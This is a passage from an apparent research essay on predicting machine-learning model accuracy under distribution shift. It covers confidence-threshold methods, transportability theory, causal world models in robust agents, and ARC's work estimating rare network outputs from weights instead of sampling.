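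These studies suggest that internal measurements add the most information beyond the model's outputs when the new inputs differ only superficially from inputs on which researchers have already located the mechanism. In such cases, a forecaster could often get the same information by reversing the change and running the model again. When the change can't be reversed, internal measurements add little or nothing, although only one of these studies tested such a case, on two models.

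## What can be proved about predicting from outcomes and from process?

Unlike an experiment, which covers only the models and shifts tested, a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, although real cases may not meet them. The relevant theorems establish limits on what a forecaster can learn from outcomes, but some of these limits also apply to one who knows the solution process completely.

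### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Suppose a forecaster has a model, labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and wants to predict the model's accuracy on the target. A network's confidence scores often don't match its accuracy on the target, even when they do on the source, so the model's average confidence on the target inputs may be a poor estimate.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the scores differently. Their method finds a threshold t such that the share of source answers with confidence below t equals the model's error rate on the source. It then counts the target answers below the same threshold:

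P_{x~P} [ s(x) < t ] = error rate on the source

predicted error rate on the target = P_{x~Q} [ s(x) < t ],

where s(x) is the model's confidence in its answer to x. If a model gets 10% of the source inputs wrong, and 10% of its source answers have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 23% of its target answers fall below 0.62, the predicted accuracy is 77%. The method doesn't need every answer below the threshold to be wrong. It needs the right answers below the threshold to be as numerous as the wrong answers above it, which is true on the source by construction.

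The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate from how often two copies of a model, trained with different seeds, give different answers. The last column shows the threshold method with answer entropy as the confidence measure.

| Source and shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
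| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.89 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's categories into broader classes. In the rows for new subpopulations, the target contains kinds of animal or object that belong to a familiar class but were missing from the training data. The threshold method still did best there, but its estimates were typically off by 11 to 18 points, so an operator could hardly use them.

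Labelled results from other shifts improved one estimate, but it remained less accurate than the threshold method, which used no labelled targets. Garg and colleagues took an estimate based on how far average confidence drops and corrected it with a line fitted to labelled targets from familiar subpopulations. On new subpopulations, the correction reduced the average error from 24.41 to 13.26 points. The threshold method had an average error of 10.22 points in the same comparison.

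### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues analyze a simple case where the threshold method always works. Each input has one feature that always indicates the right class, sometimes strongly and sometimes weakly, and a spurious cue that usually does. The classifier adds the two with fixed weights. It makes mistakes only when the cue indicates the wrong class and the reliable feature is too weak to outweigh it. Its least confident answers also come from inputs where the two conflict.

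Suppose the cue misleads on 10% of source inputs and the classifier gets half of those wrong. Its error rate is 5%, so the method sets the threshold just above the least confident 5% of answers, all of them on inputs with a misleading cue. If the cue misleads on 40% of target inputs, the error rate and the share of answers below the threshold both rise to 20%, so the method predicts the error rate exactly.

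The accuracy of the method's estimate depends on how the target distribution differs from the source. If inputs with a strong reliable feature become rarer, the classifier gets more of the inputs with conflicting features wrong, and the method overestimates the classifier's accuracy. The forecaster would have to know which kind of change has happened.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. Their theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the complete source distribution, including the right answers, and the complete distribution of target inputs, without their right answers. Without assumptions about the classifier, the forecaster can determine its target accuracy if and only if this information, together with assumptions about the shift, fixes how likely each answer is to be right for every target input.

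The "if" part is simple, since anyone who knows the right answers can check the model's answers against them. The proof of the "only if" part starts with two worlds that both fit the forecaster's information but differ in the right answers to some target inputs. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever 1 is more likely in the first world than in the second, and 1 wherever 1 is less likely in the first. This classifier has a higher error rate in the first world. Since the forecaster has the same information in both worlds, any method gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one.

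A small medical example shows how large the difference can be. A classifier reports an illness whenever an X-ray contains a shadow. In the source hospital, half the patients are ill, and shadows appear in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the target hospital, only 36% of X-rays contain a shadow. There are at least two explanations:

| What stays the same | Share of target patients who are ill | Classifier's accuracy |
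|---|---|---|
| How often the ill and the healthy have shadows | 10% | 72% |
| How often patients with and without shadows are ill | 35% | 83% |

The first explanation makes sense if the illness causes the shadow and is simply rarer at the target hospital. The second makes sense if the shadow is an old scar that raises the risk of illness, and fewer people there have the scar. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves, in which any method that is right under one explanation must be wrong under the other.

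Knowing the classifier's solution process doesn't help here. The forecaster in the theorem already has the model and can run it on any input. A complete account of the model's internals would explain how it turns an X-ray into an answer, but the model goes through the same steps in both cases. The cases differ in which patients are ill, and the model's internals can't show that. Likewise, nothing inside the carrying model could show that users have switched from base ten to base eight without saying so.

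(Since the theorem is about arbitrary classifiers, there are exceptions. A classifier that answers yes or no by tossing a fair coin is right half the time in every world, and someone who knew that this was its process could predict its accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Few useful classifiers are like this.)

The theorem does not apply to addition in a fixed base, because arithmetic determines the right answer to every sum, whatever the source contains. The model's accuracy on any set of sums is therefore fully determined, and the forecaster's remaining difficulty is the computation needed to find it. Testing the model and analyzing it can both help with that.

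### Accuracy by type of input

Statisticians face a similar problem when they apply the results of a medical trial to a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a result transportable if researchers can calculate it for the new population from the trial and observations of that population. In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, measure the treatment's effect in each age group, and want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the Los Angeles effects, weighting each by that age group's share of New York's population.

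For a model's accuracy, this is the same calculation as the earlier one for addition problems sorted by carry structure. In general form, it is

acc_Q = Σ_z Q(z) × acc_P(z),

where z is a type of input, Q(z) is the share of that type in the target, and acc_P(z) is the model's accuracy on that type in the source. Suppose a model gets 99% of sums without carrying right and 60% of sums with carrying. If nine target sums in ten need no carrying, its accuracy will be 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. If half of them need no carrying, it will be 79.5%.

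Whether accuracy within each type stays the same depends on the choice of types. Suppose the forecaster doesn't think of carrying and sorts the sums by layout instead. Half the source sums are printed horizontally and half vertically, and 10% of the horizontal sums and 50% of the vertical ones need carrying. If layout itself doesn't affect accuracy, the model scores 95.1% on horizontal sums, 79.5% on vertical ones and 87.3% overall.

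Now suppose every target sum is horizontal. The formula predicts 95.1%, which is correct if the target consists of more sums like the horizontal ones in the source. But if the target is the whole source collection reprinted horizontally, 30% of the sums need carrying and the true accuracy is still 87.3%. Sorting the sums by whether they need carrying gives the right prediction in both cases.

Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills, which in their example depend on age but don't affect how people respond to the treatment. The treatment's effect may differ for New Yorkers if their skills differ because they are older, but not if their skills differ only because they learn languages earlier. Someone who has recorded skills but not ages can't tell these cases apart, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transporting a result requires knowing the mechanisms that make the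 populations differ.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives an algorithm for turning such knowledge into predictions. The researcher must supply a diagram of causes and effects that marks where the two populations may differ. If the diagram permits transport, the algorithm returns a formula for applying the experimental results from one population to the other.

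### Where the types come from

The knowledge that Pearl and Bareinboim require is mostly about the populations, not the process that produces the outcome. A model with fixed weights meets part of their requirement automatically, because it gives the same answer to the same input in both distributions (apart from any deliberate randomness). If the right answers are also unchanged, accuracy within a type of input can change only if the mix of inputs within that type changes. Even then, accuracy stays the same if the model gets all the inputs in that type right or all of them wrong.

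Someone who knows the process can find such types. The matching model fails exactly when a column that adds up to 9 is directly left of a column that adds up to 10 or more. Sorting sums by this pattern gives one type with 0% accuracy and another with 100%, so the formula is right for every mix of sums, including sums of untested lengths. Sorting them by whether they need carrying would be less reliable for this model, because some sums with carrying contain the pattern and others don't.

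Testing can also find types. In 1,000 random three-digit sums, the matching model gets about 90 wrong. The pattern appears in all of those sums and in none of the others, so a search through features of neighbouring columns would find the pattern. We would still be assuming that the same rule applies to twenty-digit sums. An account of the process could support that assumption, but only if it covered how the model handles longer sums.

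A forecaster can use results from a second distribution to test whether accuracy within each chosen type is stable. If accuracy is 99% without carrying and 60% with carrying in both collections, the forecaster has some reason to trust those types. If accuracy on horizontal sums is 95.1% in one collection and 87.3% in the other, layout is a poor way to sort the problems. This check requires only outcomes, but it can't rule out a change in accuracy within a type that occurs only in the target distribution.

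Garg and colleagues compare their threshold method with an earlier one, Mandoline, which lets users supply functions that sort inputs along the direction in which the distribution is shifting. When Mandoline sorted inputs only by the model's confidence, its average error on ImageNet's natural shifts was 6.50 points, compared with 0.80 for the threshold method. Confidence is easy to measure without any theory of the model, but sorting by it doesn't necessarily give stable types.

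### What success under many shifts reveals

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that does well enough under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. An agent here is any system that makes decisions to achieve a high score, including an ordinary classifier.

"Well enough" means low regret. Regret is the difference between the expected score of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing decisions from the available information:

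regret = E[score of the best policy] − E[score of the agent's policy].

The theorem requires the regret to be at most some small number δ after every shift in the set. Each shift changes one or more quantities in the environment, which may include ones the agent can't observe. A shift can fix a quantity at some value or alter it by a rule that depends only on its current value, such as adding 2. The set also includes every random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no further training.

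An observer who knows the scoring rule and sees the agent's policy after each shift can work out which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent is optimal, the result is exact for every quantity that affects the score directly or through the agent's information. This holds for almost all tasks, and the exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when a cause changes how much an outcome varies but never its average.

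### Recovering a cause from a bet

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet in the morning, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With probability q, someone turns on the sprinkler overnight. Otherwise, someone covers the lawn so it stays dry. The agent knows q but not which happened.

If the sprinkler wets the lawn with probability p, the chance of a wet lawn is q × p. An optimal agent switches its bet from "dry" to "wet" when this chance rises above one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, the observer can infer that p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

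The observer can repeat the exercise with the sprinkler forced off, so that only rain can wet the lawn. The agent would then bet on "dry", so the alternative is now that someone soaks the lawn. If the agent switches from "wet" to "dry" at q = 0.714, the chance of a wet lawn without the sprinkler is 1 − 0.5 / 0.714, or 30%. The observer has now learned from the agent's bets that the sprinkler raises the chance of a wet lawn from 30% to 80%, without looking inside the agent or asking it about sprinklers.

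The observer recovers a less accurate model from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret is at most 0.02, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.6125 and q = 0.6375, so the observer can only place the sprinkler's effect between about 78% and 82%. With regret of up to 0.1, the range is 73% to 89%. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret for small regret, and that weak causal links can become undetectable. They also tested the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments.

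### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem supports the outcome side in one respect, because outcomes under enough shifts show what an agent has learned about its environment, whatever the agent's architecture or training. It also gives the process side some support, because if an agent relies on a correlation that one of these shifts breaks, it will have high regret under that shift.

But the recovered causal model describes the lawn and the sprinkler, not the steps by which the agent decides how to bet. Richens and Everitt deliberately leave open how the agent produces its policy. One agent might calculate q × p each time, while another might look up its bet in a very long table with entries for closely spaced values of q. If their bets are the same, the observer recovers the same causal model from both. In this sense the two agents contain the same information, much as the Clock and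 Pizza networks give the same sums.

Researchers have to look inside a network to learn how it stores and uses such information. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The theorem couldn't have provided this evidence about the solution process.

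The theorem is also of limited use for forecasting. It assumes that the agent has low regret under the whole set of shifts, so a forecaster who could establish this would already know how the agent performs under all of them. Real tests cover a finite number of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that success on a smaller set would still reveal some causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success on the next shift. Bounds from randomly sampled distributions address performance on the next shift more directly.

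They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any such shift, and for a different scoring rule in the same environment. Someone who extracted the model from the sprinkler agent could use it to plan how to keep the lawn dry. The theorem doesn't show that the agent itself would do so if given that goal, because it covers only the information in the agent's policy, not how the agent would use that information elsewhere.

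The proofs cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment in ways that affect its score. This rules out most control tasks, such as driving, but not classification. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to control tasks like these, and the title of a later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), claims that it does.

The theorem also implies that the X-ray classifier can adapt to changes in how common the illness and the shadows are only if it has information about whether illness causes shadows or shadows cause illness. Labelled X-rays from one hospital usually can't settle this, however many there are. A classifier trained only on them therefore usually lacks the same information as the forecaster in the theorem of Garg and colleagues.

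### Competing with sampling

When the right answers are fixed, the remaining question is whether examining the model can take less computation than testing it. *Competing with sampling* proposes a general answer, the matching sampling principle. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, which may be too rare to observe in tests.

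The principle concerns the average output of a network over random inputs. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is the failure rate. Sampling estimates it by averaging the network's outputs on N random inputs, and the squared error is about the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every network has a reasonably short explanation of its structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling, in about the same computing time. The algorithm must derive its estimate from the structure and may not assume that the inputs it has tried are representative of the rest.

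One of the Center's examples is a circuit that reads 100 bits but whose output depends only on the first ten. An explanation that identifies those ten bits doesn't give the circuit's average output, but it lets an algorithm compute that average exactly by trying each of their 1,024 possible settings once. If the output is 1 about half the time, sampling 1,024 random inputs instead would leave a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

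The advantage is much greater for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which occurs once in a million inputs. The catastrophe then occurs about once in 10^18 inputs, so observing it directly would take about that many samples. Someone who knows the structure needs only about three million samples to estimate the three separate probabilities and can then multiply them. However, this estimate depends heavily on the assumed structure being right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

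The principle is a conjecture, and the Center has no formal definition of what it means to derive an estimate from structure. The first version had a loophole because the explanation could simply state the average, so the current version requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. These explanations could be as large as the network and need not be intelligible to people. Even if the principle is true, a forecaster might therefore use an explanation of the network's process without anyone understanding it.

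### Estimates from the weights of random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Center report a case in which calculation does better than sampling. They study simple networks made of successive layers of units, with randomly chosen weights. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the goal is to estimate one particular network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input.

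The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones describe how much each value varies and how the values vary together, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and works out how each layer changes them. A layer first combines its inputs using the weights, which changes the cumulants by a simple rule. It then applies a function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm has to approximate how this second step changes the cumulants.

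The average output of a single ReLU is easy to calculate when its inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would have a standard error of about 0.006. In later layers the values are no longer exactly normally distributed, so the algorithm tracks higher-order cumulants to correct for the difference. Tracking more orders takes more computation.

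Wu and colleagues prove that, when the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of units in each layer). The proof assumes that the function applied to each unit is a polynomial, which ReLU isn't, but their experiments with ReLU gave similar results.

The researchers tested networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had between a tenth and a hundredth. A hundredth of the squared error means a typical error one tenth as large. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked four orders of cumulants did worse than sampling. According to the Center's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*,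 the algorithms often took longer to run despite using fewer operations, because the researchers hadn't optimized the code for the hardware.

### Rare outputs

To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that an output was 1 if a certain internal value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. That many samples are of little use for estimating probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, where guessing zero has a smaller error than sampling.

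For probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, a hundred times lower than 1 in 5,695, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value. A tester with 5,695 samples would have a 99% chance of seeing no such output. By the 3/n rule, the tester could then conclude only that the probability was below about 1 in 1,900. The algorithm outperformed all the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

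This is the best evidence that information about the process can give a more accurate estimate than outcomes can with the same resources. It doesn't show that the information is necessary, because enough samples would give an equally accurate estimate. But nobody could draw enough samples for an event with a probability of one in 10^18.

### Trained networks and real inputs

These results don't yet extend to trained networks, which are the ones people use. The algorithm works because the values inside a wide random network approximately follow a bell curve, and only the simplest departures from it matter. Training can make some complex departures matter too, and there are too many possible ones to track them all. The Center suspects the algorithm would need advice on which to track, updated at each step of training, but has not yet found a way to produce that advice.

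In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. Wu and colleagues also list even random networks as open problems when they are very deep and narrow.

The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. To predict performance under a shift, a forecaster would replace the source distribution's formula with the target's. The forecaster would also need a formal rule for scoring answers. Board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments can meet these requirements. Wu and colleagues leave open how to handle a distribution known only through samples, such as the questions people send to a language model.
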